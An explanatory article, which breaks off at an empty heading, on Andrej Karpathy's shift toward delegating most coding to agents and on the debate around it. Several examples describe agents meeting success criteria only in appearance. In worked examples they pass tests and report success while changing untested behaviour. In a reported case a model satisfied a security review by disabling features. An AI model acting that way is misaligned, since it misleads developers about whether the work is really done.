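# Andrej Karpathy's January 2026 report that coding agents write 80% of his code

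## Karpathy, coding agents and the January 2026 notes

On 26 January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published "A few random notes from claude coding quite a bit last few weeks", a long post on the social network X. Claude is the AI company Anthropic's family of language models. Karpathy reported that within a few weeks he had gone from doing about 80% of his coding himself to leaving about 80% of it to coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again in a loop, using tools such as a terminal (a window for typing commands to the computer). He considered this the biggest change to his workflow in roughly two decades of programming, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He also listed many things that the agents still did badly.

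The same day, a user of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, shared the link in a thread titled *A few random notes from Claude coding quite a bit* (bigwheels, 2026), which drew more than 800 comments. The notes seem at odds with an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 17 October 2025, in which Karpathy said of agents that "they just don't work".

### Karpathy's career

Karpathy took his doctorate at Stanford, where he worked on neural networks for images and language and designed the university's first course on deep learning. According to his website, he was a research scientist and founding member at OpenAI from 2015 to 2017, then director of AI at Tesla until 2022, where he led the computer vision team for the Autopilot driving system, and he worked at OpenAI again from 2023 to 2024. In July 2024 he announced Eureka Labs, an education company. Simon Willison, a programmer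 who blogs about language models, wrote at the time that the company planned to have a human teacher design the course and an AI assistant guide students through it. Karpathy was running Eureka Labs when he wrote the January notes, and he did not work for any of the companies whose agents he was praising. On 19 May 2026 he announced that he had joined one of them, Anthropic. He joined the team that handles pre-training, the very large training runs that give Claude its core knowledge. According to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic*, he was also to help launch a group that uses Claude to speed up this research.

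Karpathy wrote the January notes as a user, but anything he has written in praise of Claude since 19 May 2026 comes from an employee of the company that sells it. He was still independent in February 2026, when he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). A suspicious reader might discount the January notes a little because he took the job less than four months later, but they include a long list of faults, which one would not expect in a sales pitch.

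### By hand, by autocomplete, by agent

A programmer who codes by hand reads the existing code, decides what to change, writes each line, runs the program and reads the errors. Most of this happens in an integrated development environment (IDE), an editor with tools for reading, writing and debugging code.

AI autocomplete suggests the next few words or lines as a person writes code, and the person accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. GitHub Copilot is the best-known example. Karpathy liked it early on. In a remark that Willison posted in April 2024, he wrote that doing without it was "like insisting to walk when you can take a bike", though he added that it got the hard things wrong. With autocomplete, the person still decides where the next line goes, and each suggestion is short enough to read before accepting it.

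The chat window is an intermediate option. *Coding with LLMs* (2025) records a routine that Karpathy described in the spring of 2025 for code he professionally cared about. He put everything relevant into the model's context (the text available to the model when it answers), described the next single change, and asked for a few possible approaches with their pros and cons before he let it write any code. Then he picked one and asked for a draft. With this routine, the person has to bring the code to the model, take the answer back, run it, and return with the error message if it fails.

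With a coding agent, a person describes a task in ordinary words and comes back to a finished change, which may span many files. The person may never see the attempts the agent made along the way.

### How an agent fixes a failing test

Willison defines coding agents by a loop in which tools compile, run or test the code a model has written, and the model continues from the result. In July 2026 he had Claude build a small coding agent from two prompts. It had only six tools, which list files, search files, read a file, write a file, replace a passage in a file, and run a command. The documentation shows the agent receiving a one-line instruction to fix a failing test (a short piece of code that checks whether other code does what it should).

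Take an invented case. A program has a function that turns typed text into a date. A new test feeds it 26/01/2026, expects 26 January, and fails. The programmer types "fix the failing date test", and something like this follows:

1. The model receives the order along with a description of the tools. It cannot touch the computer itself. It can only produce text, and some of that text takes the form of a request, here to run the test.
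2. The surrounding program runs the test and hands back the error: "26/01/2026" does not match the format month/day/year. The function expects the month first, and there is no 26th month.
3. The model asks to read the file that holds the function, and the contents come back with line numbers.
4. It asks for an edit that puts the day before the month. In Willison's agent the model must quote the old passage exactly, and the tool returns a diff, a listing of the lines that went out and the lines that came in.
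5. It runs all the tests again. The new one passes, but an older test, which uses the American date 01/26/2026, now fails.
6. It reads that error and edits again, so that the function tries the day first and, if that gives no valid date, the month first. Now every test passes. The model asks for no more tools and reports that it has fixed the problem.

Nobody typed anything between the order and the report. The tests served as the success criteria, the checks an agent uses to decide when its task is done, and the work passes them. But the program used to read 03/04/2026 as 4 March and now reads it as 3 April, a change that no test covers. A careful colleague would probably have stopped at the fifth step and asked how the program's users write their dates. A good part of the dispute about agents concerns cases like this, where the code runs but rests on a mistaken assumption.

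Longer jobs use the same loop with more turns. In February 2026 Karpathy described an agent that built a dashboard for video analysis from a task in plain English. It worked for 30 minutes and solved problems on its own, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, and he estimated that the same job would have taken a weekend three months earlier. In March he let an agent adjust the training code of a small language model for two days without supervision. Roytburg (2026), in *Andrej Karpathy, OpenAI founding member and inventor of 'vibe coding'*, reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which Karpathy said also cut a larger model's training time by 11%. Both are Karpathy's accounts of his own projects. They show how long an agent could keep working on a task that suited it, but are little evidence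 of how often agents fail.

### The program around the model

The surrounding program in the date example is the harness. It gives the model its tools, files and instructions, and carries out the model's requests. Karpathy was writing mostly about one harness, Claude Code, which Willison describes as Anthropic's terminal coding agent. OpenAI's harness is called Codex. The basic loop fits in a small program, but the commercial products have grown much larger. Willison counted 950,933 lines of code in Codex in July 2026.

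The harness also affects how well the model works. The programmer Armin Ronacher found that newer Claude models sometimes added invented fields when they called the edit tool of Pi, a harness from outside Anthropic. Pi rejected those calls and prompted the model to retry, although the edit itself was usually right. Older Claude models did not have this problem. Willison reports Ronacher's guess that Anthropic had trained the newer models on Claude Code's edit tools. If so, a judgement of Claude as a programmer is also a judgement of the harness, and people who disagree about the model may have run it in different harnesses.

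Several features of this setup let the person step in, and the date example shows where each would have helped. An instruction file, called CLAUDE.md in Claude Code, is a text file of standing instructions that the agent reads when it starts work. A line saying that users write the day first would have settled the matter, if somebody had thought to include it. Plan mode makes the agent propose a plan for approval before it changes any code. *Claude Code #4*, a post from February 2026, quotes an announcement by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code: "Have Claude map out its approach before making any changes." A programmer who saw "try day first, then month first" in such a plan could have objected before the agent wrote any code.

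On a team, the finished change usually then goes to colleagues as a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it is merged into the shared codebase. For the date function, the reviewer reads perhaps half a dozen lines. An agent can just as easily submit several thousand, and then the reviewer's time becomes the scarce resource.

In his notes, Karpathy describes working with a few Claude Code sessions on the left of his screen and an IDE on the right, where he looks at the code and edits it by hand. A reader copied this passage into a Hacker News thread (bigwheels, 2026).

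### Vibe coding

That arrangement is quite different from the practice Karpathy had made famous a year before. In February 2025 he posted about "a new kind of coding I call 'vibe coding'", in which one gives in to the vibes and forgets that the code exists. In the full post, which Willison reprints, Karpathy said he spoke his requests aloud to an AI editor running on a Claude model, accepted every change without reading the diff, and pasted error messages back in with no comment. If a bug persisted, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He thought this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

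The phrase "vibe coding" spread far beyond programmers, and Collins Dictionary made it word of the year. Its meaning also broadened, and by March 2025 Willison was complaining that people used it for any code a language model wrote. He argued that if a person has reviewed, tested and understood the code, it is not vibe coding, even if the model wrote every line. Karpathy replied that Willison's article was good and that he rarely went "full out" himself. More often, he said, he still looked at the code and tried to learn how the pieces worked.

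The narrow meaning of "vibe coding" is the useful one because it distinguishes who writes the code from whether anyone reads it, a distinction the word "delegate" blurs. By that meaning, the January notes do not describe vibe coding, however large the agents' share of the code. Karpathy later adopted the term "agentic engineering" for supervised work, in which one directs agents while keeping professional standards of quality. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes him as saying that vibe coding raises the floor of what everyone can do in software, whereas in agentic engineering "you're still responsible for your software just as before".

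### What is in dispute

In October, Karpathy thought agents were not ready for demanding code, but by January he thought programmers should have agents write most of their code and watch them closely. Cherny goes further and has Claude write practically all of his. Sceptics say the change is overstated or its drawbacks are hidden, and *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* suggests that it may apply more to new or personal projects than to existing software. These sources disagree about whether agents improved abruptly at the end of 2025, whether agents still guess when they should ask and write more code than needed, and whether the extra code becomes finished software. They also disagree about whether a person must still read all the code, what happens to the skill of people who stop writing it, and how far Karpathy's experience holds for other programmers.

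## The October 2025 view: agents are not ready for demanding code

When Karpathy spoke to Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, he had just spent a little over a month writing a program called nanochat with almost no help from coding agents. He had released it, he said, "yesterday or the day before", so his opinion in the interview was of the tools as they stood that week. The change he reported in January came within about ten weeks of the interview.

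### What nanochat is

Nanochat is a small codebase with everything needed to build a simple ChatGPT-style chatbot. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, puts it at around 8,000 lines, mostly Python using PyTorch (a library for training neural networks), plus a little Rust. Karpathy suggested renting a machine with eight H100s, Nvidia's processors for AI work, at about $24 an hour. After four hours, at a total cost of roughly $100, the model can hold an almost coherent conversation. A single script runs the whole pipeline. The project page of *nanochat* lists the stages as cutting text into the units the model reads, pretraining, finetuning, evaluation, and serving the finished model on a web page.

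Karpathy wrote nanochat as the final project for a course at Eureka Labs. He advised students to put the code on one monitor and rebuild it on the other without copying and pasting. People were supposed to read this code, so an unnecessary line was a fault even if the program ran.

Somebody on X asked Karpathy how much of the code he had written by hand. His reply, which a reader copied to Hacker News, was "basically entirely hand-written (with tab autocomplete)". He had tried the Claude and Codex agents a few times and found them "net unhelpful", possibly because the code was "too far off the data distribution". A model's data distribution is roughly the range of examples it learned from, and models tend to do best on code like what they have seen often. One Hacker News reader joked that this must be why models had always been useless to him. He had a point, because people can use that explanation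 to excuse almost any failure unless they can say what was unusual about the code. Karpathy explained in the interview what was unusual about his.

### Synchronising gradients across eight GPUs

His example comes from nanochat's training code, which adjusts the model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that determine its output. In the forward pass, the program runs some text through the model and measures how badly the model predicts the next word or piece of a word. In the backward pass, the program calculates how the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient. A part of the program called the optimizer then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error.

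Nanochat does this on eight GPUs, the processors in the rented machine. Each GPU holds a copy of the model and works on different text, so each computes a different gradient. The program has to average the eight gradients before the optimizer uses them. In the simplest form of the calculation, with θ for a parameter, η for the step size and g₁ to g₈ for the gradients:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₈) / 8

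new θ = θ − η × g

Suppose a parameter is 1.00 and the step size is 0.1. Four GPUs compute a gradient of 0.6 and the other four compute 0.2. The average is 0.4, so every copy of the parameter moves to 0.96. If the program skipped the averaging, four copies would move to 0.94 and four to 0.98. The GPUs would then be training different models, and the program might well keep running without an error message.

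PyTorch's Distributed Data Parallel (DDP) container wraps a model and automatically exchanges gradients between the GPUs during the backward pass. Karpathy instead wrote his own routine, which synchronises the gradients inside the optimizer's step. The models "couldn't get past that," he told Patel, and kept suggesting that he use DDP.

In most code for eight GPUs, a missing DDP container probably would be a bug, and a good human reviewer might have asked about it once. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi thought a model could reasonably assume that almost nobody writes their own version of DDP. He thought the problem was that telling the model otherwise did not overcome this assumption. He had also seen models repeatedly try to make the same unwanted change.

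Karpathy also complained that the models added try-catch statements, which intercept errors so that a program can handle them, where he was happy to rely on his own assumptions. They used outdated functions and made the code longer and more complicated. He said he could clean all this up, but that the help was then "not net useful".

Patel wondered why the models struggled when the techniques in nanochat had already appeared in papers, and perhaps in other people's code. Karpathy answered that "they know, but they don't fully know". A model might know a technique and still fail to fit it to the style and assumptions of a particular codebase. This is a narrower criticism than saying models can only copy, and I think the DDP example supports it rather well.

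He also agreed with Patel that this weakness mattered for forecasts that AI would soon automate AI research. Such research needs code that nobody has written before, and Karpathy gave the models' weakness at writing it as a reason for his longer timelines.

### Why he preferred autocomplete

Karpathy described three ways of working. Some programmers reject language models and write everything themselves, which he thought was probably no longer right. Others, including him, still write a lot of the code but let autocomplete finish what they have started. A third group asks a model to implement something and lets it do the work. He called this last approach both "vibe coding" and "the agents".

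Karpathy liked autocomplete because it let him specify what he wanted with very little typing. Moving the cursor to the right place and typing the first few letters gave the model the location and a strong hint about the code. With an agent, he had to describe all of that in English. Autocomplete also let him put the gradient routine where he wanted it without arguing with an agent about DDP. Zvi had the same experience with prose. By the time he had worked out how to get a model to write something, he might as well have written it himself.

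Karpathy did use agents for some of nanochat. He partly vibe-coded the report that nanochat generates, since nothing critical depended on that report. Agents also helped him rewrite the tokenizer, which splits up the text, in Rust, a language he did not know well. He had a Python version he fully understood and tests for the Rust version, and the models' training data included plenty of Rust. For some questions, he pasted the whole codebase into GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, if he had 20 minutes to spare. He often found the answers "surprisingly good" compared with a year before.

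His three categories leave out the person who has an agent write the code and then checks it closely, which is how he was working by January. He had come fairly close to working this way on the Rust tokenizer, when he let a model write code in an unfamiliar language because he had good ways to check the result.

### The "decade of agents"

The most widely repeated line from the interview, "they just don't work", was part of Karpathy's answer when Patel asked why he spoke of a "decade of agents" while others were calling 2025 the year of agents. It was not about nanochat. Karpathy said that early agents such as Claude and Codex were "extremely impressive" and that he used them daily, but that people would be working on the remaining problems for about ten years. He asked Patel to think of an agent as an employee or intern, and said Patel did not give his employees' work to Claude or Codex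 because the agents could not do it.

Besides more intelligence, he named several missing abilities:

- Multimodality means handling images, sound and video as well as text.
- Computer use means operating ordinary software, for instance with a mouse and keyboard.
- Continual learning means keeping what one has learned from one job to the next.

He explained that language models lack continual learning. Each new session starts from the same state, with nothing in the model's context. He suggested that people turn some of the day's experience into lasting knowledge while they sleep, and that models have no equivalent. An instruction file is only a partial substitute, because somebody has to keep it up to date.

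Karpathy's ten-year estimate was an intuition, based on about 15 years of watching predictions about AI. He considered the problems difficult but solvable, and said "it just feels like a decade to me". He had also worked on agents too early himself, at OpenAI, where he tried to build one that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. It earned rewards too rarely to learn much by trial and error, and he came to think that researchers had needed capable language models first.

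Zvi thought a decade was far too long, unless Karpathy meant something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He also criticised Karpathy for expecting AI to progress at about the same pace over the next ten years as over the last ten, despite the huge investment and the help AI developers were already getting from AI. Karpathy soon changed how he worked, which is some evidence for Zvi's view, at least about coding.

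The interview caused a stir. *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes a chief executive who thought that if this didn't pop the bubble, nothing would. Karpathy had not meant to be that gloomy, and in a follow-up post, which Schwarz dates to 18 October, he described his timelines as "5-10X pessimistic" by the standards of San Francisco's AI house parties but still optimistic next to those of AI "deniers and skeptics". *OpenAI Cofounder Karpathy Says Great AI Agents Are Still a Decade Away* (Weber and Renbarger, 2025) likewise distinguished Karpathy, who expected the technology to succeed eventually, from critics who believe that generative AI has fundamental limits.

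### The march of nines

Karpathy's best argument for slow progress came from his five years working on self-driving at Tesla. A system that works 90% of the time has one "nine" of reliability. At 99% it has two nines, and at 99.9% it has three. He said that every additional nine takes about the same amount of work, although it removes fewer failures than the one before:

| Reliability | Failures in 100,000 attempts | Total work, if each nine takes one unit |
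|---|---:|---:|
| 90% | 10,000 | 1 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 100 | 3 |
| 99.99% | 10 | 4 |
| 99.999% | 1 | 5 |

By Karpathy's rule that each nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, a demonstration that works 90% of the time represents only a fifth of the work for a product that needs five nines. He remembered having a perfect ride in a Waymo self-driving car in about 2014, but more than a decade later he still did not consider self-driving solved. He guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines during his time there. The rule is one engineer's rough generalisation, and equal amounts of work need not take equal time, particularly if many more people and computers are put to work on the problem.

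He thought serious software needed the same patience, because a mistake could create a security hole and leak the personal data of millions of people. Weekend projects were different because little depended on them.

Patel objected that much of the work on self-driving had gone into perception and common sense, which newer AI models already had to some degree. Karpathy doubted that the models provided so much of this without further work. Patel also pointed out that another copy of a model costs far less than another car, and Karpathy accepted that software should spread faster than anything physical.

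I think a more important difference for coding is that a programmer can test and read a change before anybody uses it, while a car's mistake can hurt someone at once. So an agent that succeeds nine times out of ten may be useful if its work is quick to check. Suppose ten tasks would each take an hour by hand. If checking each of the agent's attempts takes 15 minutes and the programmer redoes the one failure, the total is three and a half hours. If the code is so dense that each check takes 50 minutes, the total is nine hours and 20 minutes, and the agent saves only 40 minutes. Nanochat was probably closer to the second case.

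The march of nines is a good argument against leaving agents alone with important software, but a much weaker one against letting them write code that a person then checks. Karpathy suspected that even Waymo's driverless cars relied on people at remote control centres ("We haven't actually removed the person"), though he said he did not know the details.

### Did January contradict October?

In January, The Decoder compared Karpathy's earlier remark about agents, "they just don't work", with his new notes and called the change a "dramatic reversal". Its report on the interview, *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says agentic AI is years away*, had correctly explained that he was comparing agents with interns and skilled employees. Willison had noticed at the time that Karpathy was using "a different definition of agents" from his own. Willison agreed that no AI would replace a human employee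 and learn on the job in 2025, but by his definition, coding agents that were very good at running tools in a loop had already arrived.

Much of the contradiction goes away when the two meanings are kept apart. Karpathy could have agents write most of his code in January and still believe that none of them could replace an employee. His January notes are about coding, and in them he does not withdraw what he had said about continual learning or computer use in general.

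The distinction doesn't explain everything, because he had also criticised coding agents in the narrower sense. He found them no use for most of nanochat, called autocomplete his "sweet spot", and said that Claude Code and Codex still felt like an elementary school student. He did change his mind about whether agents should write most of his code, but in February he repeated his low opinion of the October tools.

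Karpathy's figures show that he handed larger pieces of work to AI, but they do not show that AI's share of his code rose from 20% to 80%. *Karpathy's Claude Code Field Notes* reproduces his original wording, which gives "80% manual+autocomplete coding and 20% agents" for November, and 80% agents and 20% "edits+touchups" for December. November's 80% therefore included some code written by AI autocomplete.

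*As workers fear for AI job cuts, Open AI co-founder says AI* (Coacci, 2025) quotes Karpathy's October follow-up, in which he wanted a model to "make fewer assumptions" and to ask when it was unsure. He also disliked getting "mountains of code that I'm told works". In January he still complained that agents made wrong assumptions, failed to ask questions and wrote bloated code, but he now found them well worth the trouble.

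Karpathy's later work on nanochat gives a better comparison than the percentages, because the codebase was the same. According to gu-log's *Karpathy's Honest Take*, a February 2026 post, agents still could not handle an open-ended request to make nanochat better. They also failed at tasks that required understanding why he had deliberately written something a certain way, which sounds a lot like the DDP problem. But he called them "still incredibly net useful" for clear, limited tasks with a person overseeing them. His two attempts to have them run experiments unsupervised had not really worked. His successful two-day run came in March.

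### "Never felt this much behind"

Karpathy's change of mind was already public a month before the January notes. On 26 December 2025 he wrote on X, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer" (full post in *AI 149 3*). He felt he could be ten times more powerful if he learned to combine the available tools properly, and that failing to do so was a "skill issue", slang for a failure that is the player's fault and not the game's. He wrote that programmers now had to understand agents, their permissions, their memory and much else, and compared this to being handed a "powerful alien tool" without a manual.

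In a follow-up, Karpathy compared it to a weapon that mostly fires pellets, sometimes misfires, and once in a while produces a laser beam that melts the problem. He praised Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November, and thought anyone who had not kept up over the previous 30 days had an outdated view.

The next day, a post titled *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* compared these remarks with his October preference for autocomplete and suggested that Opus 4.5 might explain the change. One commenter was impressed by the models' coding but said they still lacked continual learning (or a context long enough to hold a whole codebase) and general computer use, both of which Karpathy had listed as missing in October.

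He was also building different things. Around the same time, he let Claude Code explore his home automation system. It found the controllers on his network, looked up the manual online, told him which button to press and switched his kitchen lights on and off. He then started vibe coding his own control centre for the house. A hobby project like that is much easier to hand over to an agent than nanochat, so his choice of projects may explain some of the change in how he worked.

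The December post also makes the timing less clear than his later summary does. In October he blamed the poor results on the models' "cognitive deficits", and in February he dated the breakthrough to December. But on 26 December he blamed his own lack of skill, and the tools he thought he had failed to exploit had appeared "over the last ~year".

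## The January 2026 view: delegate most of the code and watch it closely

Karpathy opens the January notes by saying that he went from 80% manual work plus autocomplete and 20% agents in November 2025 to 80% agents and 20% edits and touch-ups in December. He attributes the change to the latest improvement in the models. "I really am mostly programming in English now," he adds, a bit sheepishly. Crnjanski, in *Andrej Karpathy Admits Software Development Has Changed for Good*, quotes his admission that this "hurts the ego a bit", though Karpathy finds the power to change software in large "code actions" too useful to give up.

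The Decoder left out autocomplete and reported 80% manual coding for November, which makes the change sound like a switch from human to machine work. Part of the change was from approving AI code a line or two at a time to approving it a task at a time. Karpathy also left out autocomplete in a later conversation, when he said the split between writing code himself and delegating to agents had gone from 80-20 to "like 20-80".

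Karpathy doesn't explain what the percentages measure. They could be shares of lines, tasks or hours, which can differ a lot. If an agent writes 800 lines while a programmer types 200, the agent has written 80% of the lines, but the programmer may have spent most of their time reading the agent's code. The figures are best taken as his impression of his own habits. The 20% for agents in November fits what he had told Patel in October, when he was using Claude and Codex every day but still preferred autocomplete.

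### Why he kept the IDE

Models still made mistakes, and for code that mattered Karpathy would "watch them like a hawk, in a nice large IDE on the side". He thought two ideas popular among users of coding agents in January were "too much for right now": that programmers no longer needed an IDE, and that they should run swarms of agents.

His reason was that the mistakes had changed. A syntax error, such as a missing bracket, usually stops the program from running, and the agent reads the error message and fixes the mistake before the person sees the code. Karpathy was now finding "subtle conceptual errors" of the sort a hasty junior developer makes, such as a wrong assumption about what the user wants. Code with that kind of error often runs without producing an error message, so a person has to find the mistake by reading the code. An IDE is good for this because a reader can jump from a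 function to every place in the program that uses it.

Karpathy ran "a small few" Claude Code sessions in Ghostty, a terminal program, beside his IDE. Plan mode helped, but he wanted a "lightweight inline plan mode", presumably something quicker for small changes. A few simple instructions in CLAUDE.md had not fixed the wrong guesses and overlong code he complained about. He still called working this way "a net huge improvement" and could hardly imagine going back.

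A swarm is many agents working on one project at once, often with another agent assigning the tasks. In his January newsletter, Willison called web browsers the "hello world" of coding agent swarms, after the tiny program that beginners write first. In the Hacker News thread that bigwheels started, one reader shared a headline in which the technology site The Register advised people to check the code of such a browser "before believing the hype". Others were much more excited, including the policy writer Dean Ball, whom *Claude Codes* quotes as believing that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code "is basically AGI".

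Karpathy doesn't explain his objection to swarms, but it follows from his advice to watch. Suppose an agent works for an hour and produces a change that takes 15 minutes to read. One person can then keep up with four agents. Fifty agents would produce 12.5 hours of reading every hour, and most of their code would go unread.

Karpathy qualified his caution about swarms with "for right now", and it lasted about a month. *Claude Code #4* reports that Anthropic announced agent swarms in early February, along with its next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Later that month, Karpathy himself recommended something close to a swarm. gu-log's *Programming is Becoming Unrecognizable* (2026) quotes his view that programmers had most to gain from setting up long-running "orchestrator Claws" (agents in the style of OpenClaw, a program that runs agents continuously) to manage several coding sessions in parallel.

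### Tenacity

Karpathy's first reason for putting up with the mistakes is that agents never get tired or demoralised, and they keep working on a problem long after a person would have put it off to another day. He describes watching an agent struggle with a problem and solve it 30 minutes later as a "feel the AGI" moment. It made him think that stamina had been a core bottleneck in his work.

The video dashboard he described in February is a good example of the kind of job he meant. According to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, the agent set up login keys for the machine, installed vLLM (a program that runs language models for other programs to use), downloaded a model and measured its speed. It then built a server and a web page, set them up to run as a permanent service, and wrote a report. The work takes little deep thought, but any stage can fail for many mundane reasons,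 and a person doing it by hand on a Saturday might well give up partway through.

Almost every stage also has an obvious test, such as whether the login works or the server responds. An agent can keep trying usefully only if it can detect when it has failed. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu describes a job from mid-2025 that had no such test. Luu asked Codex to find which change, between two dates, had introduced a bug in how a user interface behaved. The code had no tests, and Luu did not feel qualified to write one for this bug. Codex answered immediately instead of struggling for half an hour. The model was an older one, so the case doesn't establish how the agents of January would perform, but it does show that stamina helps little when an agent has no reason to doubt its first answer.

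### Doing more, as well as working faster

Karpathy was certain he was finishing his planned work faster, but he didn't know how to measure the speedup and didn't think it was the main effect. erdscribe's *Karpathy on Claude Code*, a close paraphrase of the notes, gives his two reasons for calling the effect an "expansion". He could write programs that had not been worth the effort before, and he could work on code he had lacked the knowledge or skill to touch.

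The distinction affects how one counts the benefit. Suppose a small tool would take eight hours to write by hand and would save its owner three hours over its lifetime, so it isn't worth writing. If an agent cuts the writing time to one hour, the tool becomes worth having, and the owner gains two hours. Two ways of measuring speed get this figure wrong. Comparing the eight hours with the one gives a saving of seven, which is far too high because the owner would never have spent the eight. Timing only the work that programmers were going to do anyway leaves out the tool and gives a saving of zero.

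In *Expansion, Not Speedup*, Li describes building a chatbot at a bank to answer staff questions about a convoluted policy document full of cross-references. The chatbot had to work reliably even when people deliberately tried to trick it. Li thinks this would have needed a team a few years earlier. A reader in the Hacker News thread used the extra capacity to build custom tools, try out several designs and test all of the code, which programmers rarely have time to do.

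Expansion can also mean more people writing code. Willison looked at the public code contributions of Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops. Lütke made 1,658 contributions in a year, which were sparse in the summer and autumn and much more frequent from December to February. Willison had seen the same pattern among other people whose jobs constantly interrupt them. An agent can keep working while they are in a meeting.

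Karpathy's second kind of expansion makes it harder to follow his advice to watch the agent like a hawk. A programmer who couldn't work on some code before because he didn't understand it is poorly equipped to spot a subtle conceptual error in it now. Zvi's experience is a partial answer. In *Claude Code #4*, he describes building a Chrome extension in a programming language he doesn't know. He can usually debug it because he understands the logic of what it is supposed to do. That works for a browser extension whose owner uses it every day and notices when it malfunctions, but it would be a poor way to supervise, say, encryption code, which can seem fine to its user and still be insecure.

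### Success criteria in place of steps

"Don't tell it what to do, give it success criteria and watch it go," Karpathy writes in the notes. He recommends moving from imperative instructions, which list the steps, to declarative ones, which describe the desired result, so that agents can work for longer without help. In the spring of 2025, his routine for serious code was nearly the reverse. He described a "single, concrete incremental change" and chose the approach himself before he let the model write anything, according to *Coding with LLMs*.

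He suggests several ways to do it. One is to have the agent write tests first and then make the code pass them. Another is to connect it to a web browser through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving models access to tools, so that it can open the page it has built and check whether the buttons work. A third is to have it write a naive algorithm that is very likely to be correct, and then ask it to make the algorithm faster without changing the results.

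The advice about naive algorithms is older than coding agents. In *importance of naive solutions*, softwaredoug (2022) urged programmers to always write the "dumb, slow, but obviously correct version" first and keep it permanently for comparison.

Karpathy's suggestions work well together. For example, a shop might want to know how many pairs of items on its price list add up to exactly 50 euros.

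1. The programmer asks for the simplest possible version, which adds up every pair of prices and counts the pairs that come to 50. Anyone can see that this is right. But a list of n prices has n × (n − 1) / 2 pairs, so 100,000 prices mean about five billion additions.
2. The programmer has the agent write tests with known answers, and reads them.
3. The order is then: "Make this run in under a second on 100,000 prices. All tests must still pass." It does not mention how.
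4. The agent tries something, runs the tests, times the result, and repeats until it meets both conditions.

A good solution goes through the list once. For each price, it calculates the price that would complete the pair (for 20 euros, another 30) and looks up how many earlier items have that price. This takes about 100,000 quick look-ups instead of five billion additions.

Now suppose the agent makes a small mistake. Its program remembers which prices it has seen but not how many times it has seen each one. The results for a few short lists are:

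| Prices in the list | Correct number of pairs | Result of the faulty fast version |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10, 40, 20, 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 10, 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 20, 30, 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 30, 30, 20 | 2 | 1 |

If the tests contain only the first three lists, the faulty version passes and the agent reports success. Even a fairly careful tester might have stopped at the third list, because it includes a repeated price. The program goes wrong only when the repeated price comes before its partner. It will then undercount on the shop's real list without any error message.

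The naive version can produce the right answer for any list, so the programmer can ask for a few thousand random short lists and require the two versions to agree on all of them. The range of possible prices affects how well this check works. If each list has five prices drawn at random from 10,000 possible ones, only about one list in a thousand contains a repeat, and the check could easily miss the fault. With only ten possible prices and a target of 11, about 70% of the lists contain a repeat, and the fault shows up almost at once.

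Lütke used the technique on Liquid, the language Shopify uses for web page templates. He had an agent run a long series of optimisation experiments, and Willison reports that Liquid ended up 53% faster. A plug-in kept a running file of the experiments.

A criterion can also fail by leaving out something that everybody took for granted. In October 2026 Willison posted a team's account of asking GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to apply the fixes from a security review. Afterwards nothing worked, because the agent had "made the insecure things secure by turning them off" and marked every feature to be switched on again later. The team also needed to specify that the product should still do what it did before, a condition people rarely think to write down for a colleague.

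Teams need more of these checks as agents write more code. By September 2026 Cherny was listing the checks Anthropic uses, in a passage Willison quotes: lots of tests, automatic style rules, trial runs of the whole product by Claude, and daily fuzzers. Fuzzers are programs that feed the code unusual input, much as the random price lists do. Cherny warned that without these checks "you can end up with a mess that is hard to maintain".

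This approach doesn't work for some goals. A Hacker News reader doubted that game developers could write "true success criteria" in advance, since a game depends so much on how it looks and feels. Another reader replied that agents were still useful for trying several versions of an idea and throwing most of them away. A person has to judge those versions, so the agent can't loop for long on its own.

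A declarative request isn't necessarily checkable. *Karpathy's Claude Code Field Notes* illustrates his advice with a request for the names of all users in a file who are over 30 and live in Beijing. The request describes the result and leaves out the steps, as he recommends, but it gives the agent no way to check whether its list is right.

The day after Karpathy's post, someone turned his complaints and advice into an instruction file that anyone could add to their agent. *Andrej Karpathy Guidelines* (2026) reproduces the file's examples, which are not Karpathy's own words. One changes "Fix the bug" to "Write a test that reproduces it, then make it pass". According to Agentpedia's *Karpathy Claude Code skills guide*, 226,645 people had starred the file on the code-sharing site GitHub by 30 October 2026. A star is a bookmark, so the count indicates how many people liked the idea, not whether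 the file improves anyone's code. Karpathy had already found that his own simple instructions were not enough.

### Enjoyment

Karpathy finds programming more fun with agents, which he hadn't expected. He says they remove much of the "fill in the blanks drudgery" and leave the creative part. He also gets stuck less often and has more courage to start things, because he can nearly always find a way to make progress with the agent.

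Other programmers felt the same. Willison quotes David Crawshaw, who was having more fun than ever because so many of the programs he wished he had time to write "actually exist". Crawshaw was enjoying the same expansion that Karpathy described.

Karpathy knew that plenty of people felt the opposite, and he expected agents to divide engineers who mainly liked coding from those who mainly liked building things. Willison had already posted a prediction of a similar split on 2 January, between "outcome-driven" people, who are eager to put their work in front of users, and "process-driven" people, who find meaning in the engineering itself. One reader in the thread that bigwheels started compared the second group to people who do jigsaw puzzles for their own sake. Another thought the new work was simply management and found it odd to call both jobs building.

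Karpathy's enjoyment is weak evidence that the tools work well, since people can enjoy work that produces very little. But it helps explain why he kept using agents despite his long list of complaints. He also reports that he had begun to notice he was slowly losing the ability to write code by hand.

### His open questions

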